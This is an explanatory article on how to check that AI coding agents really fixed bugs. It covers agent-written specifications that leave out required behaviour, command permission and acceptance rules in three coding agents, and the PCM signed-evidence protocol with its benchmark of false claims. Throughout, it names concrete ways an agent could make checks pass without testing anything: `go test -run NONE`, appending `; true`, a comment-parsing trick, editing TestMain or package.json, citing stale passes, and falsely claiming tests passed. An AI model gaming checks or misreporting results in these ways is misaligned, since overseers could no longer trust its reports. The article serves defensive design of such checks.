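A precise description might help an agent even if no tool can check it, so Ma and colleagues wrote a fourth version of every specification in structured English, with sentences such as "when this happens, the system shall do that". They scored the patches on the hidden tests alone, and then on the tests plus a second condition.

| Specification | Formal: tests alone | Formal: both conditions | Prose: tests alone | Prose: both conditions |
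|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied to the agent | 95.1% | 94.2% | 97.8% | 80.0% |
| Written by the agent | 84.8% | 84.7% | 84.2% | 57.2% |

As a description, prose worked at least as well as the formal languages. The difference appears only under the second condition, where the loss was 0.9 points with supplied formal specifications and 17.8 with supplied prose. When the agent wrote its own specification, the loss was 0.1 points with formal specifications and 27.0 with prose. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap left by the tests.

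The second condition, however, differed between the two cases. For prose, it was the audit for any difference from the developers' patch. For a formal specification, the agent had to prove that a version of its code met the specification, and a panel of language models had to agree that this version matched the patch.

When the specification is supplied, the formal condition is demanding because the agent cannot weaken what it has to prove. But it covers only the specified behaviour, while the audit can cover any behaviour of the program. Separating these effects would require running the audit on the patches from the formal runs as well.

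The comparison of 0.1 with 27.0 is much weaker evidence, because Claude proved its code against its own specification and could pass by writing one that required little. The loss of 0.1 points shows that Claude could usually prove what it had chosen to prove, but it doesn't show how many of those patches the audit would have overturned. Having to write a specification also did not help Claude repair more bugs, as it repaired 84.8% with one and 85.0% without.

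Ma and colleagues examined such specifications in a separate experiment, in which Claude saw only the bug report and the code. Language models judged each specification, and on average 56% had none of these faults:

| Fault | Average share of specifications |
|---|---|
| It leaves out part of the behaviour that the bug report asks for | 42.5% |
| Correct code would not satisfy it | 13.1% |
| Wrong code for the functions it covers could satisfy it | 3.9% |
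| Its precondition excludes legitimate inputs | 3.1% |
| It assumes something false about unchanged code | 1.9% |

Claude's specifications were rarely empty and were usually strict about the functions they covered, but they often covered too few. In the Django task where `escape` and `urlize` both had to change, such a specification might describe `escape` exactly and omit `urlize`. Running it against the original code would not reveal the omission, because the original `escape` would fail it.

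### Why the two studies point in different directions

The favourable result in *SWE-Proof* depends on specifications that the agent under test did not write, whereas in *Verified but Vacuous*, models wrote both the specifications and the programs.

| | Li's system in *Verified but Vacuous* | VCG in *Verified but Vacuous* | Supplied specifications in *SWE-Proof* | Claude's own specifications in *SWE-Proof* |
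|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information available to the writer | The task | The task | The task, the developers' patch and the hidden tests | The bug report and the code |
| Judgement of the specification | Whether it has a postcondition, and names in it | Hidden tests, then right and wrong answers | Mutants, wrong programs and language-model auditors | Language-model auditors |
| Tasks | Short functions in Python | Short functions in Rust | Repairs in large Python projects | Repairs in large Python projects |
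| Main result | 1.9% to 2.7% pass the binding check | 40.7% of programs that pass the tests also pass the specification checks | 94.2% of tasks solved with a proof | 56% of specifications pass the audit |

Comparing the second and fourth columns of results shows that the studies largely agree. A model that had to write its own specification produced an adequate one about half the time. The exact percentages are not comparable because the judges used different standards and VCG's figure covers only programs that had already passed the tests.

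How a specification falls short depends on the task. For a short function such as sorting, one postcondition can cover the whole requirement, and the usual fault is that the postcondition is missing or too loose. A repair in a large project may change several functions, so a specification can describe one of them exactly and still omit most of the requirement.

The supplied specifications are also the hardest to obtain in ordinary work, because their writers started from a correct patch, which a user asking an agent to fix a new bug does not have. Someone who understands the request would have to write the specification, or review the agent's version, mainly for missing behaviour.

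Some requests do not fit this kind of specification. Ma and colleagues tried the same method on 266 larger Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For 22 of them, they could not build a formal specification in any of the three languages. In 16 of those 22, the developers had only renamed or moved code. Such changes do not affect the values the program computes, so a specification of those values cannot distinguish finished work from untouched code.

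## Restricting which commands count as a check

A command policy is a rule about the text of a command line, for example that the line must begin with `go test`. It takes less work than writing a specification or strengthening a test suite, because somebody writes the policy once and a program applies it to every run, while the other two take new work for each task.

A command policy can serve as a permission rule, which determines whether the agent may run a command, or as an acceptance rule, which determines whether a successful run counts as evidence about the agent's work. The shop's owner risks little by letting the agent run `go test` with any arguments, because a run that selects no tests does no damage. But if a supervising program accepts the refund fix after any successful `go test` command, the agent can get the fix accepted with a run that selects no tests.

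Conversely, a command that makes a real payment and then requests the refund twice might provide excellent evidence about double refunds, but the owner would probably want to approve each run.

### What the rules in current agents decide

The makers of three coding agents publish the syntax of their command rules. Anthropic documents the rules for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Rules* covers Codex, and Google's *Policy engine* covers Gemini CLI. A user who wants to cover `go test` with any arguments could write:

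| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | `Bash(go test *)` | `pattern = ["go", "test"]` | `commandPrefix = "go test"` |
| What the agent compares with it | The text of the command | The command's list of words | The start of the command's text |
| Possible decisions | Allow, ask, deny | Allow, prompt, forbidden | Allow, ask the user, deny |

All of these rules determine whether a command may run. The agent program applies them before the command starts, so the decision cannot depend on the exit code or on how many tests ran. Codex's rules are narrower still, because "allow" means the command may run outside the sandbox (an environment that limits what commands can reach) without the user's approval.

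The rules do have an advantage over instructions in a prompt. Anthropic notes that Claude Code enforces the rules itself, whereas instructions only influence what the model tries to do. Vercel's tutorial relied on instructions to stop an agent from claiming that tests had passed when none had run.

Permission rules tend to be broad because users don't want to answer the same question repeatedly. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, the standard test command for JavaScript projects, the user can choose to stop being asked about `npm test *`. This saves a rule that allows `npm test` with any arguments in that repository. An operator who reused the saved rules as a list of accepted checks would therefore also accept runs whose arguments select no tests.

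Combined commands also need different treatment for permission and acceptance. A shell, the program that interprets command lines, can run several commands from one line. Claude Code splits such a line and runs it without asking only if every part is allowed. This rule works for permission because two harmless commands are usually harmless together, but it doesn't work for acceptance. Both parts of the line `go test ./refund; true` are harmless. However, `true` does nothing except return zero, and the shell reports the exit code of the last command, so the line succeeds even if every refund test fails.

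Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to let the download program `curl` reach only GitHub. The rule fails to match a valid request if an option comes before the address, so the user may have to approve a harmless command by hand. If an acceptance rule fails to match a genuine test run in the same way, the result is a false reject.

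Codex lets the writer of a rule attach examples of commands that should and should not match, and tests the rule against them when loading it. An operator who listed `go test -run NONE` as a command that should not match `["go", "test"]` would find out on loading the rule that it is too broad to serve as an acceptance rule.

### One test run under four rules

Suppose the shop's supervising program accepts a fix when a command matches a rule and returns zero. The operator tries four rules, each stricter than the last. The first three are regular expressions, a notation for text patterns in which `^` marks the start of the text and `$` the end:

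1. `go test` anywhere in the line
2. `^go test`, which fixes the start
3. `^go test( [\w./=-]+)*$`, which fixes both ends and allows any number of arguments made of letters, digits and a few punctuation marks
4. exactly the string `go test ./refund`

The first four commands in the table return zero even if the refund function pays twice. The last one runs a sound test and returns its actual result.

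| Command | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `echo go test` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| `go test ./refund; true` | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| `go test -run NONE ./refund` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| `go test ./refund`, with no test files there | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `go test -run "^TestRefundOnce$" ./refund` | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

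The first rule requires only that two words appear in the line, so it accepts an `echo` command that prints them. The second ensures that the line starts by running Go's test command, but the line's exit code may come from another command. The third also ensures that the exit code comes from the test command. Its end marker, `$`, helps only because the rule also restricts the characters before it. If the operator had written `^go test.*$`, where `.*` stands for any text, the rule would accept the same single-line commands as the second.

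The third rule does not restrict the arguments, which in Go determine which tests run. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, gives the example of `go test -run NONE`, which selects no tests and still exits with code zero. Any rule that fixes only the beginning of the command allows such commands, including the three rules in the earlier table.

Requiring an exact command string prevents the agent from changing the arguments, but it doesn't ensure that there are test files to run. Go treats a file as a test file only if its name ends in `_test.go`. If the agent saves its tests as `refund_tests.go`, the package may have no test files, and the approved command then prints "[no test files]" and returns zero.

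The last row shows that strict rules can reject a legitimate command. The command runs only `TestRefundOnce`, but the third rule doesn't allow its quotation marks and anchors, and the fourth rule rejects it because it doesn't exactly match an accepted string.

Copying a rule from one agent to another can also change which commands it matches. In Claude Code, `Bash(go test ./refund)` expresses the fourth rule, since a rule without an asterisk matches only that exact command. A Codex pattern is always a prefix, so `["go", "test", "./refund"]` also matches the same command followed by `-run NONE`.

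Gemini CLI matches its regular expressions against a JSON string containing the command, such as `{"command":"go test ./refund"}`. Google warns that `^` and `$` therefore refer to the start and end of the whole string. A pattern ending in `refund$` would never match this example, because a quotation mark and a brace follow `refund`. Without the `$`, the pattern would accept extra arguments. To exclude them, an operator has to include the closing quotation mark in the pattern.

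### A record that the agent did not write

Ghosh designed an acceptance rule for agents that send each other messages. If a coding agent tells a second agent that the refund tests passed, the second agent normally has only the first one's word for it. Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM) attach evidence to such a claim in four steps:

1. The coding agent asks to run a command. A program called the signer, which the agent cannot control, records the decision in a log.
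2. An executor, also outside the agent's control, runs the command and reports the result to the signer, which adds it to the log.
3. The agent writes a message claiming that this command passed, and attaches the relevant records. The signer signs the message.
4. The receiver checks the signature and the records, then reaches one of three verdicts on the claim.

The agent can't write to the log, and the receiver can detect an altered record by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from data. For a claim that tests passed, the verdicts are:

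| Verdict | When the receiver reaches it |
|---|---|
| Proven | The executor ran exactly the claimed command, and it succeeded |
| Unproven | The message has no evidence, the only matching result is the agent's own report, or the receiver doesn't recognise the tool as one that runs shell commands |
| Failed | The claim does not name a single test command, the evidence is altered or contains no such run, or the executor recorded a failure |

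A receiver must not act on a message with a failed claim, and should treat an unproven claim as only the sender's word. The middle verdict, "unproven", separates missing evidence from evidence of failure. In Ghosh's trials, removing the evidence from 60 honest messages made all 60 unproven rather than failed.

Distinguishing the executor's record from the agent's own report addresses one kind of self-attested check. The agent can run the tests itself and describe the result in detail, but its claim remains unproven. The signer identifies who reported a result by the connection the report arrived on, so an agent can't pass off its own report as the executor's by relabeling it.

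This protects the record of the exit code, but not everything that determines the exit code. If the agent has edited a Go package's `TestMain` function to exit with code zero, the executor will still record a success. The receiver also has to trust the signer and the executor, because whoever controls the signer can fabricate any record.

### What PCM accepts as a test command

Even an honest record of a successful command can support a false claim if the command succeeds whether or not the tests do. PCM therefore requires the claimed command to satisfy three conditions:

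- It consists of plain words, without characters such as `;`, `&`, `|`, `$`, `#`, `*` or brackets.
- It begins with one of 42 listed runners, such as `pytest`, `go test`, `cargo test` or `npm test`, written exactly as in the list.
- It contains no option that only prints help or a version number, or that only lists the tests. Shortened forms such as `--he` also count, because some runners accept them.

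An earlier draft of PCM allowed more characters and used a Python library, `shlex`, to find where one command ended and the next began. The library and the shell do not always agree. Ghosh gives this example:

```
pytest -q tests/x.py#|| true
```

`shlex` treats the `#` as the start of a comment and finds a single pytest command in the line, but the shell treats a `#` in the middle of a word as an ordinary character and continues to `|| true`, which runs `true` if pytest fails. A receiver that relied on `shlex` would therefore count an exit status of zero as a pytest success when it might have come from `true`.

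PCM forbids every character that a shell and a word splitter can interpret differently. Ghosh could instead have tried to imitate the shell more closely, but shells differ from one another, and so do the libraries that imitate them. If two receivers parse a line differently, one may mark a claim as proven while the other rejects it.

Codex takes a similar approach to permission. It splits a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by a few operators. Otherwise, it applies the rules to the whole script. Claude Code asks the user when it can't fully parse a command. PCM has no user to ask at that point, so the claim fails.

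The rule rejects some honest commands:

| Honest command | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|
| `go test -run "^TestRefundOnce$" ./refund` | It contains `$` |
| `pytest tests/test_*.py` | It contains `*` |
| `CI=1 pytest` | It begins by setting a variable |
| `uv run pytest` | It starts pytest through another program, and that form is not on the list |

An honest agent can usually rewrite a command to fit the rule, for instance by naming the test files instead of using an asterisk. Ghosh therefore treats a claim whose command breaks the rule as failed rather than unproven. The claim fails even if the agent attaches no evidence, so omitting evidence can't improve the verdict.

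A proven claim still shows only that the exact command ran through the executor and returned zero. The list of runners excludes `echo` but accepts `go test -run NONE`. Ghosh acknowledges this and requires receivers to compare the command with their own list of accepted commands, which amounts to the exact-string rule from the shop example.

### A benchmark of false claims

Ghosh also built a benchmark to measure how many false claims PCM would let through. It contains 926 messages, 712 of them false, in 16 classes such as invented events, altered records and expired permissions. The messages come from real runs in which test suites passed or failed, programs fetched web pages and people approved requests.

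| Result for the 712 false messages | Number |
|---|---|
| Rejected | 626 |
| Passed on as unproven | 76 |
| Accepted | 10 (1.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 2.6%) |

PCM accepted ten false messages, missing its design target of zero. All ten relied on stale evidence, a true record of something that a later event had undone. In five of them, a test suite passed, somebody changed the code, the suite failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender cited the first of two writes to the same file.

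The rate is higher for test results alone. Across its classes, the benchmark has 150 false messages claiming that tests had passed, and five of these (3.3%) were accepted. The rate among real agents would depend on how often they cite old results, which the benchmark does not measure.

For comparison, Ghosh modelled six existing agent protocols, and the models accepted between 504 and 712 of the false messages. Most of these protocols check who sent a message but not whether its content is true. The comparison used models that Ghosh wrote from the protocols' specifications rather than the protocols' own software.

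Ghosh designed the protocol, chose the classes of false claim and wrote the benchmark. In the first full run, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 false messages. Ten of these involved stale evidence, and the other 13 concerned internet addresses and approvals. Ghosh repaired the faults, added 47 messages and ran the benchmark again, so the final figure comes largely from messages that had already guided the repairs. In the audit by Bhardwaj and colleagues, checks repaired in this way then accepted 23.3% of a new family of mutants.

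The benchmark contains no vacuous test suites. Ghosh discusses the case of an agent that truthfully reports a suite chosen to be vacuous, but does not measure it. The labels could not have exposed such a case, because the benchmark counts a claim about tests as true if the suite's latest run returned zero. Its suites use pytest, so an empty suite would have returned 5 and counted as a failure. But if a suite's tests contained no assertions, a claim that it passed would have counted as true. The 1.4% is therefore an estimate of how often PCM accepts false reports about events, not of how often the reported checks are weak.

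Ghosh concedes that a test runner's options, or configuration files in a directory where the agent can write, can make a suite pass without checking anything meaningful. A receiver that compares the whole command with its own list of accepted commands can control the options but not the configuration files, because those never appear in the command.

### Evidence about an older version

In the current version of PCM, a receiver can limit stale evidence by refusing old records. Ghosh recommends limiting the age of the oldest record in the evidence, since a sender can always add newer ones. If the receiver knows when the code last changed, it can refuse any pass recorded before then.

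An age limit can accept an outdated pass or reject one that is still valid. With a ten-minute limit, a pass from nine minutes ago counts even if the agent changed the refund function eight minutes ago, while a pass from an hour ago does not count even if nobody has touched the code since.

Ghosh has designed two more precise remedies for a later version. In the first, the sender must include every record of its session since the test run, so that any later failure of the same suite is visible. In the second, the executor copies one version of the code into a new directory that the agent can't write to, runs the tests there and records the version's identifier. The receiver compares this identifier with that of the version it is about to merge. If the code has changed since it was tested, the two identifiers differ, however recently the tests ran.

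Recording an identifier for the agent's own working directory would be less reliable, because Git, the program that tracks the versions, can be told to ignore certain files. For example, pytest automatically loads a file named `conftest.py`, which can change how tests run. If Git ignores that file, editing it can change the test result without changing the identifier.

### What an acceptance rule needs besides the command

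The exact string `go test ./refund` passes on a package with no test files, so the shop's acceptance rule needs information that the command line doesn't contain. A fuller rule might be:

```
accept if the command is exactly "go test -v ./refund"
      and an executor outside the agent's control ran it
      and its exit code is 0
      and at least one test ran without being skipped
      and every test on the required list passed
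      and the test configuration is the approved version
      and the code tested is the code the shop will deploy
```

The `-v` option makes Go print the name and result of each test. Each of the last four conditions closes a weakness that the command and its exit code leave open:

| Condition | Weakness it closes |
|---|---|
| Tests executed and skipped | The command found no tests, or skipped every test it found |
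| Required tests | Some tests ran, but an important one was missing, renamed or skipped |
| Approved configuration | A changed setting made the runner leave out tests or return zero after a failure |
| Code version | The pass belongs to an earlier version or another copy of the code |

The first condition needs both counts because some runners, including Python's, count skipped tests among those that ran. Requiring that nothing is skipped would be too strict, since a Windows-only test should be skipped on Linux. The counts also have to come from the runner's output as the executor received it, because this part of the check is self-attested if the agent supplies them.

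The count is unnecessary when the list of required tests has at least one entry, because a required test that passed must have run. But if an operator forgets to fill in the list, "every test on the required list passed" is true even when no tests ran. Keeping the count, or rejecting an empty list, prevents such a run from passing.

The list is useful only if someone other than the agent sets it before the run. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) applies this principle to experiments on AI agents. It separates sufficiency, whether the retained records are enough to recompute a result, from coverage, whether those records are the complete set. A complete record of one test run can show that the tests in it passed, but detecting that something is missing requires a list made beforehand.

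Zhu and Chang tried this on simulated purchases, committing to 30 runs in advance. The coverage check passed when all the records were present. When they withheld the final record of one run, their verifier returned "inconclusive" instead of calculating a result from the other 29. A missing required test could likewise stop the shop's program from accepting the fix, though somebody would then have to update the list if an agent renamed a test for a good reason.

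For some runners, the approved configuration matters as much as the command. `npm test` runs whatever command the project's `package.json` file specifies, and `make test` depends on a similar file. Both are among PCM's 42 runners. Even if the command must match `npm test` exactly, the agent can change what it runs by editing `package.json`.

Claude Code has rules that deny edits to a particular file. According to Anthropic, they cover its editing tools and the file commands it recognises in the shell, but not a script that opens the file directly. Anthropic recommends using the sandbox to block every program from editing the file. Ghosh proposes running the tests in a fresh copy of the project. This removes stray files but keeps any configuration that the agent included in its change, so the executor would still have to restore the approved files or compare the agent's versions with them.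 Either method can cause a false reject when the agent has a good reason to edit `package.json`, such as adding a package that the new code needs.

None of these conditions detects a mismatched check or a missing assertion. If the required list contains only the test for unpaid orders, or if the agent writes `TestRefundOnce` without its assertion, the fix can satisfy the whole rule while the shop still pays double refunds. Whoever draws up the list therefore has to read the tests, not only their names.
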